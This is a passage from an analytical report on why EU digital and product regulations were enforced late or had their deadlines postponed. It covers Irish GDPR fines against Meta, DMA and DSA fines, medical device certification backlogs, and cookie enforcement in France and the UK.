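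The GDPR's deadlines account for some of this. The other authorities have four weeks to object to a draft, and the Board has a month to rule, or two if the matter is complex. The lead authority must produce its draft "without delay", but the GDPR sets no fixed time limit for doing so.

noyb and the Irish authority disagree about the rest. According to noyb, the legal question was simple, and the authority dragged out the case after ten confidential meetings in which it had allowed Meta to use the contract argument. The authority describes a real disagreement about what Facebook's users had signed up for. noyb was a party to the case and writes like one. The Board's ruling vindicated it on the law, but a regulator can be wrong and still be quick, so the ruling doesn't show that anyone stalled.

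The Irish authority's other cases suggest that it was slow in general, even when it could decide alone. It issued its first GDPR fine of any kind in April 2020, more than 22 months after the law began to apply. That fine was €75,000 against Tusla, Ireland's child and family agency, in a case that needed no agreement from regulators abroad. Its first fine on a large technology company was €450,000 against Twitter that December. Being able to decide alone evidently helped the French authority, which fined Google within eight months of the law beginning to apply.

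### After the fine

The enforcement lag doesn't include the time between a fine and its payment. In Ireland, a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and if the company appeals, the authority can't collect anything until the appeal is over. By April 2026 the authority had imposed €4.04bn in fines and collected about €20m, of which €17m was a single fine on Meta from 2022. The fines it lists as under appeal total €4.02bn, or 99.5% of the amount imposed, and include every fine that resulted from noyb's three complaints. After the Google fine in September, the total was about €4.5bn, with barely €20m paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). By contrast, companies that appeal European Commission fines must pay or lodge a guarantee while they wait.

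Appeals are slow too. WhatsApp asked the EU courts to annul the Board's ruling behind its €225m fine. The General Court dismissed the case in December 2022, holding that WhatsApp had no right to challenge that ruling there. The Court of Justice disagreed in February 2026 and sent the case back. Four and a half years after the fine, the General Court had still not considered whether WhatsApp broke the law.

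Ireland first decided to impose a fine of €100m or more in 2021, but no company has yet paid an Irish fine of that size. Anyone who forecasts the date of the first large fine therefore needs to say whether they mean the decision or the payment.

### A faster procedure from 2027

The EU has rewritten its procedure for cross-border GDPR cases, but too late to affect any of these cases. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* records that the new law, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, was published in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025. The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 but covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

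The new regulation on cross-border GDPR enforcement mainly adds deadlines that start when an authority receives a complaint. These limit the time for the early work, which took up most of the WhatsApp investigation. The regulation also replaces some of the national differences in procedure that, in the view of McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, had hindered the old system. According to Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement*, complaints will have to include specific information before they can proceed, and an authority will be able to close one early if the violation has already stopped, though the complainant can object.

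Closing cases early could shorten the average case without bringing any fine sooner. A company that stops the conduct in time may never be fined, which is good for users but complicates any measure based on fines. Irish national law suspends payment during an appeal, so faster investigations won't speed up payment once a company goes to court.

### One enforcer, fewer steps

The Commission enforces the DMA itself, and it opened investigations of Apple, Meta and Google in March 2024, the month the duties began. It sent preliminary findings to Apple that June and to Meta that July (European Interest, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act*). On 23 April 2025 it fined Apple €500m for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200m for not giving users the choice of a service that uses less of their personal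 data (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*).

The GDPR complaints against Meta and the DMA case both concerned whether people who use Facebook and Instagram have a real choice about personalised advertising. The GDPR fines took 55 months and the DMA fine took 13.5. In the DMA case, the Commission did not have to persuade 47 national authorities. This simpler procedure probably explains only part of the difference, because the duty was also more specific and years of argument under the GDPR had already shown how Meta would defend its advertising.

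Google's DMA case took twice as long as Apple's and Meta's. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) dates the opening to 25 March 2024, the preliminary findings to 19 March 2025 and the fines to 23 July 2026. Google was fined €460m for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results in search, and €430m for restricting what app developers could offer customers outside the Play Store. Long experience with a company does not guarantee a quick decision, as the Commission had begun a competition case over Google's ranking of its own services in 2010 and fined it €2.42bn in 2017.

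Fines have come more slowly under the DSA than under the DMA, and the DSA sets no target date for closing a case. X was the first company fined under it. In July 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550m, its largest fine under the act, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). The Commission also fined Temu, another Chinese marketplace, €200m, and by late October it had endorsed the company's plan to comply (Euronews, 2026, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*).

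Meta has not yet been fined under the DSA. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 but did not issue preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram until 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). This may be partly because of the kind of duty involved. To show that Meta had handled a risk badly, the Commission examined its first four annual risk assessments and the measures Meta took in response. X's fine concerned narrower questions, such as whether a blue checkmark misled people, which are usually quicker to settle.

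### Did Washington slow the decisions?

Every company the Commission has fined under the DMA is American, and President Donald Trump has threatened to retaliate against the EU for penalising American technology companies. Kirkwood (2026), in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*, cites earlier reports that the Commission held back the Google decision because it feared Trump's reaction. She also cites a Bloomberg report that Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, blamed the DMA for "90% of the problems" in the trade talks.

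The DMA sets a timeline of 12 months for non-compliance decisions. Apple's and Meta's cases took about 13 months, and Google's took 28. The time between preliminary findings and fine was nine or ten months for Apple and Meta, 16 months for Google, and nearly 18 months for X, although the complaints against X did not change in that time.

EU officials deny any link, and one told the Guardian that tariffs had nothing to do with the timing of Google's fine, but they would presumably say so either way. Google's actions are better evidence. Its new Play Store fees took effect on 30 June 2026, three weeks before the decision, and it had started testing changes to search. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, called the cases complicated, and press reports suggested that regulators were giving Google more time to offer remedies. A regulator that wants a company to change has a reason to wait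 for such offers, even without a trade dispute.

The Commission also issued fines while the threats were live. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports one example, and *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (Chan, 2025) noted that X's fine also risked angering Washington. X was fined 27.3 months after its duties began, and the Chinese company AliExpress after 34.8 months, though AliExpress should have been fined sooner if the pressure slowed only American cases. These two cases involve different breaches, so they are only weak evidence against a general delay for American companies.

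Trade pressure may therefore have caused some of Google's delay, but it probably didn't cause most of the lags in the table. It could have added at most about 16 months, which is how far the case overran its timeline, and Google's negotiations must account for some of that. Ireland took far longer over Meta, and it issued the Facebook and Instagram decisions two years before Trump returned to office.

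The claim that pressure shrank the fines is harder to test. EDRi, a European digital rights group, called those two fines low in *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025). The Google fine looks small too. *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* (McNeil, 2026) puts it at $1bn and the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $403bn. The fine was about 0.25% of turnover, a fortieth of the DMA's 10% maximum. The part for search was less than a fifth of the 2017 fine for similar conduct.

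But fines far below the maximum are normal. British Airways paid about 0.16% of its turnover when no trade dispute was involved. The DMA's ban on self-preferencing had also applied to Google for little more than two years, and the Commission considers the duration of a breach when it sets a fine. It has not published a calculation that would show a discount. The trade dispute may also have had a subtler effect, since The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reported that Google was likely to avoid further fines after regulators praised its progress. It is unclear whether the Commission would have been as patient with a company from a less powerful country, and fines that were never imposed have no dates to compare.

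## Why were the deadlines for medical device rules repeatedly postponed?

Legislators have so far chosen to postpone medical device deadlines because a device without a notified body's certificate has to leave the market when its deadline passes. Between 2020 and 2024 they passed four laws that postponed dates for devices or laboratory tests, usually by several years. The GDPR and the platform laws, by contrast, began to apply on schedule, and the long wait came afterwards, while regulators built their cases.

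### The official dates and how far they moved

The Medical Device Regulation replaced two older directives, one for devices in general and one for powered implants such as pacemakers. The EU adopted it on 5 April 2017, together with a regulation on laboratory tests, including HIV and pregnancy tests. The device regulation was to apply from 26 May 2020. Devices with a certificate under the older directives, known as legacy devices, could stay on sale during a transition period ending on 26 May 2024.

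The laboratory test regulation was to apply from 26 May 2022. Most tests had never needed a certificate, because manufacturers could declare that they met the old rules. The original text gave those tests no transition period, so they all had to meet the new rules on the first day.

The table treats each date as a forecast by the people who wrote it. The dates come from two European Commission explanatory texts for later amendments, both titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023 and 2025).

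| Deadline | Planned date | Changed in | New date | Slip in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device regulation applies | 26 May 2020 | April 2020 | 26 May 2021 | 12 |
| Transition ends, higher-risk devices | 26 May 2024 | March 2023 | 31 December 2027 | 43 |
| Transition ends, medium- and lower-risk devices | 26 May 2024 | March 2023 | 31 December 2028 | 55 |
| Highest-risk tests with no earlier certificate | 26 May 2022 | January 2022 | 26 May 2025 | 36 |
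| The same tests, second change | 26 May 2025 | June 2024 | 31 December 2027 | 31 |
| Lower-risk tests with no earlier certificate | 26 May 2022 | January 2022 | 26 May 2027 | 60 |
| The same tests, second change | 26 May 2027 | June 2024 | 31 December 2029 | 31 |

The laboratory test regulation began to apply on 26 May 2022 as planned, but four months earlier legislators had postponed its main consequence for most of the tests it covered.

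Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, was delayed longer than any of the device deadlines. It was supposed to be ready in May 2020, when the device regulation was due to apply. According to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, companies did not have to register themselves and their devices in it until 28 May 2026, 72 months later. The regulation required registration only once the database worked, so delays to the software also delayed the requirement. The June 2024 amendment also replaced the single launch with a gradual one.

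The current deadlines are between 12 and 91 months later than the original ones. If each device deadline, each of the two groups of tests and Eudamed count once, the average delay is about 57 months. Four of the six delays could still grow, because those deadlines have yet to arrive. All six belong to one connected episode, so the average is a poor guide to EU laws in general.

Legislators moved the first date 33 days before it arrived, citing the pandemic, which nobody could have forecast in 2017. They cited it again when they extended the deadlines for tests in January 2022. But hospitals and manufacturers would have had a problem anyway. The European Commission wrote in 2025 that very few notified bodies were in place when the two regulations took effect. Designating a new one took 842 days on average. At that average, a body that applied the day the device regulation entered into force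 in May 2017 would have started work in September 2019, eight months before the regulation was due to apply. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) treats the pandemic as having made the difficulties worse, which seems fairer than calling it their cause.

### How the queue formed

The problem began with devices certified under the old directives. Manufacturers could keep selling these legacy devices until their certificates expired, or until 26 May 2024 at the latest, and then needed new certificates. Team-NB's *New MDR Transition Timelines and Notified Body Capacity* (2023), a position paper from the European association of notified bodies, explains that the new law allowed no "grandfathering". Reviewers had to reassess each device under stricter requirements for clinical evidence, without relying on earlier assessments. The law also put some devices into higher risk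 classes and covered products that the directives had left out.

Only a notified body designated under the new regulation could do that work, and designations under the directives did not carry over. In January 2023 there were 36 such bodies. Another 26 organisations had applied, but only three were close to approval. By December 2025 there were 51, with 19 designated for laboratory tests.

A designated body still had to find reviewers. According to Team-NB, the bodies competed with manufacturers, consultancies and regulators for the same experts, and new recruits needed long training before they could approve anything. Regulators had also published more than 80 guidance documents, totaling over 1,500 pages, and each new one required more training and new internal procedures. Applications often arrived incomplete, so reviewers had to request the missing material before they could begin.

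Manufacturers also applied late, partly because the first postponement had made it easy. When legislators moved the application date to May 2021, they left the end of the transition at May 2024. This cut the time between the two from 48 months to 36. It also gave manufacturers another year in which to renew their old certificates, and many did. Team-NB's members processed these renewals, and real work on the new certificates began only in 2021. The renewed certificates were valid until the end of the transition, so they would run out almost together:

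| Period | Old certificates expiring |
|---|---|
| 26 May to December 2021 | 1,139 |
| 2022 | 2,370 |
| 2023 | 4,311 |
| January to 26 May 2024 | 17,095 |

About 80% of the certificates still valid at the start of 2023 would have expired in the following year's first five months.

The European Commission blamed the delay on both insufficient capacity at the notified bodies and unprepared manufacturers. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, rejects the charge about capacity and reports that some of its members' capacity went unused in 2021. The main constraint seems to have shifted from the manufacturers to the notified bodies. At the end of 2021, manufacturers had not yet applied to replace more than 75% of the old certificates. By October 2022, the bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, which left more than 6,000 applications undecided, withdrawn or refused.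 From then on, even a manufacturer that applied promptly would have had to wait.

### Why May 2024 was impossible

The calculation takes only three numbers: the old certificates still to be replaced, the months left before the deadline, and the rate at which notified bodies issue new certificates.

required monthly rate = certificates to replace ÷ months left

At the start of 2023, the Commission counted 21,376 valid old certificates that would expire by 26 May 2024. To replace them all in the remaining 16.8 months, the notified bodies would have had to issue about 1,270 certificates a month. They expected to have issued around 7,000 in total by May 2024 if they continued at the same pace. Since they had issued 1,990 by October 2022, this implies about 5,010 more in 19 months, or 264 a month, which is about a fifth of the required rate.

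Manufacturers were bound to drop some old products and never apply for new certificates for them. But even if they had abandoned half of the old certificates, notified bodies would have needed to issue about 640 a month, more than twice their actual rate. Team-NB instead expected manufacturers to need more certificates than before, because the new rules require separate certificates for some devices that used to share one.

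Even without new applications, the backlog would also have taken until after the deadline to clear. At 264 a month, the bodies needed about 23 months to certify the 6,130 applications that had not yet led to a certificate in October 2022, so they would have finished around September 2024.

An insider could have done a similar calculation a year earlier. At the end of 2021, some 23,700 old certificates were still valid and the deadline was 28.8 months away, so notified bodies needed to issue about 825 new certificates a month. Team-NB's survey for 2021 counted 820 by then, so the bodies it covered had issued at most that many in the whole year. Team-NB doesn't cover every notified body, but the others could hardly have closed a twelvefold gap.

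Designating more notified bodies could not have made the deadline achievable by then either. Designation took 842 days on average, so an organisation had to apply by 4 February 2022 to be designated by 26 May 2024, and would then have had no time for reviews.

By December 2021, 29 months before the deadline, it was reasonably clear that the deadline would be missed. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, about 24,900 old certificates were due to expire within 36 months, which required nearly 700 replacements a month. The bodies in Team-NB's survey had issued 181 certificates by the end of 2020. That was a bad sign, but it was still possible to argue that the pandemic had blocked factory audits and that manufacturers would hurry once the law applied. That argument was much weaker by December, when the law had applied for seven months. Legislators changed the date 15 months later.

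During those 15 months, the official deadline misled anyone who took it as a forecast. In August 2022, the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators chaired by the Commission, responded with 19 measures to free up capacity, such as partly online audits, but none changed the deadline. By December, when 3,509 old certificates had expired, the group had also agreed how national authorities could let devices stay on sale while their manufacturers waited for new certificates. The Commission considered this a temporary fix that could not handle the far larger number of certificates due to expire in 2024.

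Once legislators acted, they moved quickly. Parliament's health committee asked for an urgent amendment on 5 December 2022, and nearly all the national health ministers supported one four days later. The Commission published its proposal on 6 January 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted it 68 days later.

The new deadlines were more realistic than the old ones. The notified bodies had told the Commission that they could possibly finish replacing the old certificates by December 2027, when the extended transition ends for higher-risk devices. That estimate assumed a faster pace than their existing rate of 264 certificates a month, and it left out devices that needed a certificate for the first time. At 264 a month, the total number of new certificates would have matched the 21,376 old ones towards the end of 2028, when the transition ends for all other devices. This extrapolation is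 rough because it also counts certificates for new products.

### Were the warnings forecasts or lobbying?

The first warning came from Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, which said in a position paper at the end of 2021 that its members could not review all the existing devices before May 2024 at their current speed. The rate calculation shows that the warning was correct, but the warning had an obvious weakness as evidence because one of Team-NB's stated aims is to protect its members' legal and commercial interests.

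Team-NB's 2023 paper mixes forecasts with requests. Team-NB asked regulators for fewer new guidance documents, easier ways to prove that staff are competent, and help with coordination, all of which would make its members' work easier. It also asked for faster designation of new notified bodies, which would bring its members more competitors, so the paper isn't purely self-serving. It blamed much of the delay on manufacturers, who were its members' customers and did not belong to Team-NB.

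The certificate counts are easier to trust than the explanations. A notified body accused of working slowly has an incentive to report many certificates, so a low count is credible. Outsiders could use Team-NB's figures to check its conclusion without trusting its motives.

Industry warned about the deadline, and by late 2022 the Commission was also citing urgent calls from doctors, patients, scientific bodies, national governments and the European Parliament. Their main claim was that keeping the deadline would cause device shortages. That prediction can no longer be tested, because legislators postponed the deadline. Manufacturers benefited from the claim whether or not it was accurate, because a later deadline let them delay paying for new clinical evidence.

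The Commission did little to test these claims independently. It cited urgency to explain why it skipped a dedicated impact assessment and a broad public consultation, and much of its data came from the notified bodies. It had strong evidence that many certificates would expire without a replacement. It is much less certain how many hospitals would have run out of devices they needed, since some of the devices at risk must have had certified alternatives.

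In August 2023, after the extension, Team-NB was confident that its members could certify all the remaining devices before the new deadlines if manufacturers applied in time. This forecast also suits its members, who wanted to rebut the criticism that they lacked capacity. They could blame late applications for any shortfall, but the number of legacy devices still uncertified at the end of 2027 and 2028 will be easy to count.

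### A missing certifier as a warning sign

The device rules suggest a way to check whether a deadline will hold. When a company cannot comply without something that only a third party can supply, such as a certificate, the supply of that thing matters more than the date in the law. One can count the suppliers, measure how fast they work, and compare their capacity with what the deadline requires.

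The best evidence that a shortage of notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices, led to the March 2023 extension is which devices it covered. It excluded the simplest devices, which make up most of the lowest risk class and which manufacturers themselves declare compliant. It included devices in the same class that need a notified body for some feature, such as sterile products and reusable surgical instruments. Both groups were subject to the same law and the same pandemic, and often came from the same manufacturers, so those factors don't explain why only one group got more time.

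Comparisons with other laws support the same conclusion, although those laws differ in many more respects. Companies could comply with the GDPR without an outside certificate, and its application date did not change. The AI Act's delay resembled that of the device rules, because missing technical standards and national authorities contributed to it.

However, the seven changes in the table are closer to one or two independent cases, because the same few dozen notified bodies and the same legislators were behind most of them. The sign also doesn't indicate which date will move. For laboratory tests, legislators extended the transition but kept the application date of May 2022, so a prediction that the application date would move would have been wrong.

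The rate calculation predicts the length of a postponement better than the timing of its announcement. Legislators changed the device deadlines 1 month and 14 months before they were due, and the first deadlines for tests 4 and 11 months before. A deadline still officially in place a year ahead may therefore be one that insiders already know cannot be met.

### Does postponement reward those who wait?

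A manufacturer that hires staff, gathers clinical evidence and pays for a review in time for the original deadline bears costs that a slower competitor avoids for years. If companies expect the next deadline to move too, it makes sense for all of them to wait, and their waiting helps make another postponement necessary.

The legislators tried to prevent this by attaching conditions to the extension in March 2023. It covered only legacy devices that still met the old directives, had not changed significantly in design or purpose, and posed no unacceptable risk to health. By the old deadline of 26 May 2024, the manufacturer also had to set up a quality management system that met the new rules and apply to a notified body. The manufacturer and the notified body had until 26 September 2024 to sign an agreement. A manufacturer that had done nothing by May 2024 lost the right to sell its legacy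 devices, as the original law had intended.

For certificates that had already expired, the Commission also proposed requiring that the manufacturer had signed an agreement with a notified body before the expiry date, or that a national authority had allowed the device to stay on sale in the meantime. But the legislators also removed the deadline for shops and distributors to sell legacy devices already in the supply chain.

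Team-NB offers some evidence that companies responded by waiting. It reports that applications fell from the end of 2022, when the first drafts of the extension were circulating, and that manufacturers took longer to answer reviewers' questions. But it gives no figures for the drop, and its members had an interest in receiving more applications. Applications might also have dropped because so many manufacturers had applied earlier that year. That explains the slower answers less well, because they came from manufacturers that had already applied and no longer needed to hurry.

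The five-year limit on certificates increased the advantage of waiting. For example, a company that obtained its new certificate in June 2021 would have to renew it in June 2026, but a competitor that applied in May 2024 could still sell under its old certificate until the end of 2027 or 2028. By June 2026, the first company would have paid for two reviews, while its competitor might not have completed one.

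Waiting had drawbacks, though. A company that held back in 2022 was relying on legislators to move the deadline, and it would have lost its whole European market if they had not. It also could not make a significant change to its product without losing the extension, which matters much more for software than for a surgical clamp. Some of the waiting was involuntary, because if every manufacturer had applied in 2021, the notified bodies would have had a longer queue but not many more reviewers.

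On balance, the extension rewarded manufacturers who waited, though its conditions reduced the reward. It is hard to see what else legislators could have done by 2023. Much of the harm from enforcing the deadline would have fallen on patients, and manufacturers knew it, so the threat to take thousands of devices off the market was never very credible. Legislators would have done better to act in 2020, when they could have moved both dates together or stopped manufacturers from renewing old certificates so freely.

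### The reform proposed in December 2025

In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission conceded that the repeated extensions were "only a short-term solution" that could not fix the structural problems. The European Parliament had called for changes in October 2024, and nine member states, including France and Germany, did so the following month. The Commission had begun evaluating the two regulations in 2024, well before the legal deadline of May 2027.

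The proposal, published on 16 December 2025, would reduce the demand for certification work. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), it would remove the five-year limit on certificates and replace renewals with periodic reviews based on risk. It would also put some devices, including reusable surgical instruments and software, into lower risk classes, and some of these would no longer need a notified body, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). Trevino reports that the proposal is expected to save more than €3bn a year. Devices that count as high-risk AI systems would be subject to AI rules through the device regulations instead of also complying with the AI Act.

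These changes would make the deadlines easier to meet, but they would also increase the advantage of waiting, because the companies that did the most to meet the original dates would gain least. For example, a medical software manufacturer that paid for a full review in 2021 could find that a competitor that waited never needs one.

The reform is moving more slowly than the 2023 extension did. The European Parliament's lead member on the text published a draft report with more than 130 amendments on 1 July 2026. The Parliament's public health committee voted on 3 December, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that it largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, warned the same day that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The warning may still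 be right, but the association's members include notified bodies, which would lose work under the reform.

One forecast about the reform is already doubtful. In March 2026, the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote in *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) that it expected adoption by summer. It was describing two proposals, and the Commission has since adopted the narrower one, on how notified bodies conduct their reviews. If the forecast also covered the main reform, it was wrong.

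When Trevino wrote in September, the full Parliament was expected to vote around the new year, after which it must agree on a final text with the Council. The transition for higher-risk legacy devices ends on 31 December 2027, less than 13 months after the committee's vote. Legislators changed the previous deadline 14 months before it expired, so they are already later than last time.

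## Why did cookie rules bring few penalties for years and then very large ones?

For years companies paid little for breaking the EU's cookie rules, although the EU never postponed them. The consent requirement dates from a 2009 amendment to the ePrivacy Directive, which member states had until May 2011 to write into national law. The UK met the deadline, but a year later some countries still had not, according to JD Supra. In December 2020 the French authority fined Google €100m and Amazon €35m over cookies. In September 2025 it fined Google €325m and the fashion retailer Shein €150m.

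### A year of grace in Britain

The British rule took effect on 26 May 2011. The day before, Christopher Graham, then the information commissioner, gave most websites up to a year to comply before the ICO would begin serious enforcement. The regulations contained no transition period, but the government did not expect the ICO to enforce them straight away, Pinsent Masons reported at the time. Graham warned that the ICO would hold inaction against companies once formal enforcement began. In a mid-term report he complained that few websites had complied and said they "must try harder", according to Computer Weekly's *ICO stands by unpopular UK cookie legislation with advice, warnings*.

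As the year ended, the ICO's deputy commissioner, David Smith, told reporters not to expect a "torrent of enforcement action". The ICO could issue fines, but Smith considered them "most unlikely" because cookie breaches would rarely meet the legal criteria for a penalty, ITPro reported. In *UK—ICO grace period for compliance with new cookie rules*, a note for privacy professionals, the lawyer Power (2012) also thought fines unlikely but expected the ICO to make infringing sites take steps to comply.

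Later that year the headlines became more alarming. ITPro's *ICO orders clampdown on cookie law breakers* was based on a narrower statement by Dave Evans, an ICO manager, who said the ICO was setting a deadline for websites that had ignored its letters and that formal action was likely if they missed it. Pinsent Masons' *ICO sets cookies law compliance deadline for some websites* reports that Evans also conceded the ICO had not yet issued any enforcement notices over cookies.

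The ICO mostly wrote letters. It contacted 68 popular websites in May 2012, and 88% replied that they complied or were working on it, according to IAPP's *UK ICO to focus cookie enforcement on popular noncompliant sites* (2012). Hunton's *UK ICO Releases Cookies Enforcement Report* says that by December the ICO had written to 174 organisations and was considering further investigation of another 14 websites. It had also inspected 207 websites that people had complained about, and 48 of them seemed to have done nothing. It had fined nobody, according to Gold's *ICO reports cookie law action and changes its cookie policy*.

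The ICO said the public cared more about other things. In six months it had received 550 complaints about cookies and 53,000 about unwanted marketing. But complaint numbers can't be the whole explanation, because around the same time the ICO fined Tetrus Telecoms £440,000 for spam texts after an investigation that drew only 400 complaints. The ICO also rated cookies a low threat to consumers. In February 2013 its own website went back to implied consent, which treats visitors who keep browsing as having agreed.

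No official count of cookie penalties before 2020 seems to exist for any large EU country, so the evidence that they were rare is incomplete. It consists mainly of the British record for 2012 and the French authority's own history of its cookie campaign, in which sanctions begin in 2020.

### What changed in France

In 2013 the French authority, the CNIL, advised websites that they could treat scrolling down a page as consent. The cookie rules use the GDPR's definition of consent, so the standard for cookies rose when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, even though the cookie rules had not changed. European guidelines then made clear that scrolling no longer counted, so the CNIL's advice conflicted with the law. Campaign groups, including noyb and Privacy International, were also filing complaints about online marketing.

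On 28 June 2019 the CNIL published its plan, *Online targeted advertisement* (2019). Under the plan, the CNIL would issue new guidelines in July and give companies 12 months to adapt. It would also publish a more practical recommendation on how to ask for consent by early 2020, and begin inspections six months after adopting the recommendation's final version.

The guidelines appeared on 19 July. In *Cookies and other tracking devices* (2019), the CNIL explained that the adaptation period reflected a legal requirement of foreseeability, which derives in particular from the European Convention on Human Rights. Companies that had followed the 2013 advice needed fair warning before the CNIL could penalise them for it. The grace period also partly prepared the way for fines, since companies that had been given a published rule and a date could hardly claim surprise. In 2025, the CNIL justified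 its large fines partly by arguing that the companies could not have been unaware of the rules.

The CNIL's final cookie recommendation came out about six months late. The CNIL had planned to publish it in the first quarter of 2020, and AdExchanger, in *Ad Tech Bristles At The CNIL's Consent Recommendations*, still expected it in late March or early April. Publishers and advertisers challenged the guidelines in court, and in June 2020 France's highest administrative court struck down the part on cookie walls, which shut out visitors who refuse cookies. The CNIL published the final texts on 1 October 2020 and gave companies until the end of March 2021 to comply. Refusing cookies had to be as easy as accepting them, and Wilson Sonsini's *CNIL Issues Updated Cookie Guidance* (2020) reports that the CNIL wanted a "Refuse all" option as prominent as "Accept all".

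The first very large fines came on 10 December 2020, more than three months before the transition period ended. Kaye reports in *French watchdog fines Google 100 mln euros for breaching cookies rules* that the French websites of Google and Amazon had saved advertising cookies on visitors' computers without asking first. The CNIL had said in 2019 that it would keep enforcing this older duty to ask throughout the transition. But its October 2020 press release also promised to favour guidance over inspections until March, so someone who read only that promise would have expected little enforcement that winter.

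The enforcement lag for these fines depends heavily on the starting date:

| Starting date | Months until the fines of 10 December 2020 |
|---|---|
| Consent rule due in national law, May 2011 | 114.5 |
| GDPR begins to apply, May 2018 | 30.5 |
| New French guidelines, July 2019 | 16.7 |
| End of the compliance period, March 2021 | −3.7 |

2011 is the fairest starting point for the practice that the CNIL punished, because websites already needed consent by then to set such cookies. The 2018 and 2019 dates are more useful for understanding what prompted the CNIL to act.

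After the fines, the CNIL kept to its plan. In February 2021 it reminded about 300 organisations of the deadline, according to Hunton's *CNIL Calls Organizations to Audit Their Sites and Apps for Cookie Compliance* (2021). DataGuidance's *France* reports 94 formal notices to non-compliant organisations between the deadline and May 2023.

The CNIL issued the largest fines on 1 September 2025, against Shein and Google. Shein's website, which averaged 12 million visitors a month from France, placed advertising cookies as soon as a visitor arrived and kept placing new ones after the visitor clicked "Refuse all", according to Lewis Silkin. Google had made it harder to refuse personalised advertising cookies than to accept them when a user created an account. Its €325m fine was only partly about cookies, because it also covered advertisements that looked like emails in the Gmail inboxes of 53 million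 people. The CNIL ordered Google to fix both problems within six months or pay €100,000 a day for each of two Google companies. It closed the order in September 2026, according to the case list in its *Cookies and tracking devices*.

These two fines made up about 98% of the total value of the CNIL's fines in 2025. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) puts that total at €486.8m across 83 sanctions, which leaves about €12m for the other 81. The CNIL sanctioned 21 organisations over cookies or similar trackers that year, so the typical French cookie penalty is far smaller than these two. In October 2026, for example, the CNIL fined two companies in the retail group Fnac Darty €7m.

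### Why the CNIL could act alone

Google and Shein both have their European companies in Ireland, so the Irish regulator would have handled both cases under the GDPR's lead-authority procedure. But the ePrivacy Directive has no such procedure, and France had written the directive's consent rule into Article 82 of its own data protection act. The CNIL relied on that article and decided the cases itself.

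The companies disputed this, because cookies usually collect personal data, which the GDPR also covers. Hogan Lovells' *Overview of the CNIL's deliberations in 2025* (2026) takes a similar view. The firm argues that the French act gives the CNIL a single set of powers for all its articles, so the duty to cooperate with other authorities should also apply to the article on cookies. It doesn't think the case law of the EU's Court of Justice settles the point. Law firms like Hogan Lovells have clients that the CNIL might fine, but the objection is serious, because the CNIL uses the GDPR's definition of consent without following the GDPR's procedure.

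Cases could take years even when a regulator acted alone. The Gmail fine came three years after noyb complained in August 2022, and the Shein investigation took about two years. Both were faster than noyb's GDPR complaints against Facebook and Instagram.

Cookie breaches are also unusually easy to find. An investigator can load a page, click nothing, and see which files have appeared on the device. The CNIL built a tool called CookieViz for this in 2013 and redesigned it in 2019. In January 2021 it used the tool to load the 1,000 most visited websites in France, according to its own study. The CNIL did not treat the results as proof of a breach, since a cookie may be necessary for the service and need no consent.

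However, the CNIL had both advantages well before 2019. They explain why its cases were relatively easy to bring, but not their timing. The GDPR's stricter consent standard, the organised complaints and the new guidelines fit the timing better.

### Britain's 1,000 websites

Slaughter and May's *The ICO's cookie focus is extending to ad tech* reports that the ICO returned to cookies at the end of 2023, reviewing the 100 most popular British websites and writing to 53 of them about breaches. In January 2025 the ICO announced that it had raised concerns with 134 of the top 200 and would extend the review to the top 1,000. It tested whether a site set advertising cookies before the visitor could choose, whether rejecting them was as easy as accepting them, and whether the site respected a refusal.

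The ICO reported that 979 of the 1,000 websites had passed their latest test by December 2025. Of these, 415 passed without intervention and 564 passed after the ICO contacted them, including 17 that received a preliminary enforcement notice. Counting the 21 that were still failing, at least 585 of the country's biggest websites had been breaking the rule more than 12 years after the grace period ended.

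A later test gave a much worse result. Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* quotes the company behind the test as saying that most of the UK's biggest brands had banners that "don't actually block anything". The two tests may have covered different websites and kinds of tracker. The ICO checked only advertising cookies, and a site that passed could have failed a month later.

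The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the UK's maximum fine for cookie breaches from £500,000 to 4% of worldwide turnover (Foot Anstey, *ICO's cookies enforcement strategy*, 2025). For a company with a turnover of £1bn, this is an 80-fold increase. Foot Anstey called cookies a high financial risk in the UK and considered the French fine on Shein a strong precedent. But in spring 2026, Slaughter and May's *Time to spring clean your digital marketing* found no sign in the ICO's latest update that it had issued fines in its cookie campaign or would do so.

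### The regulation that never arrived

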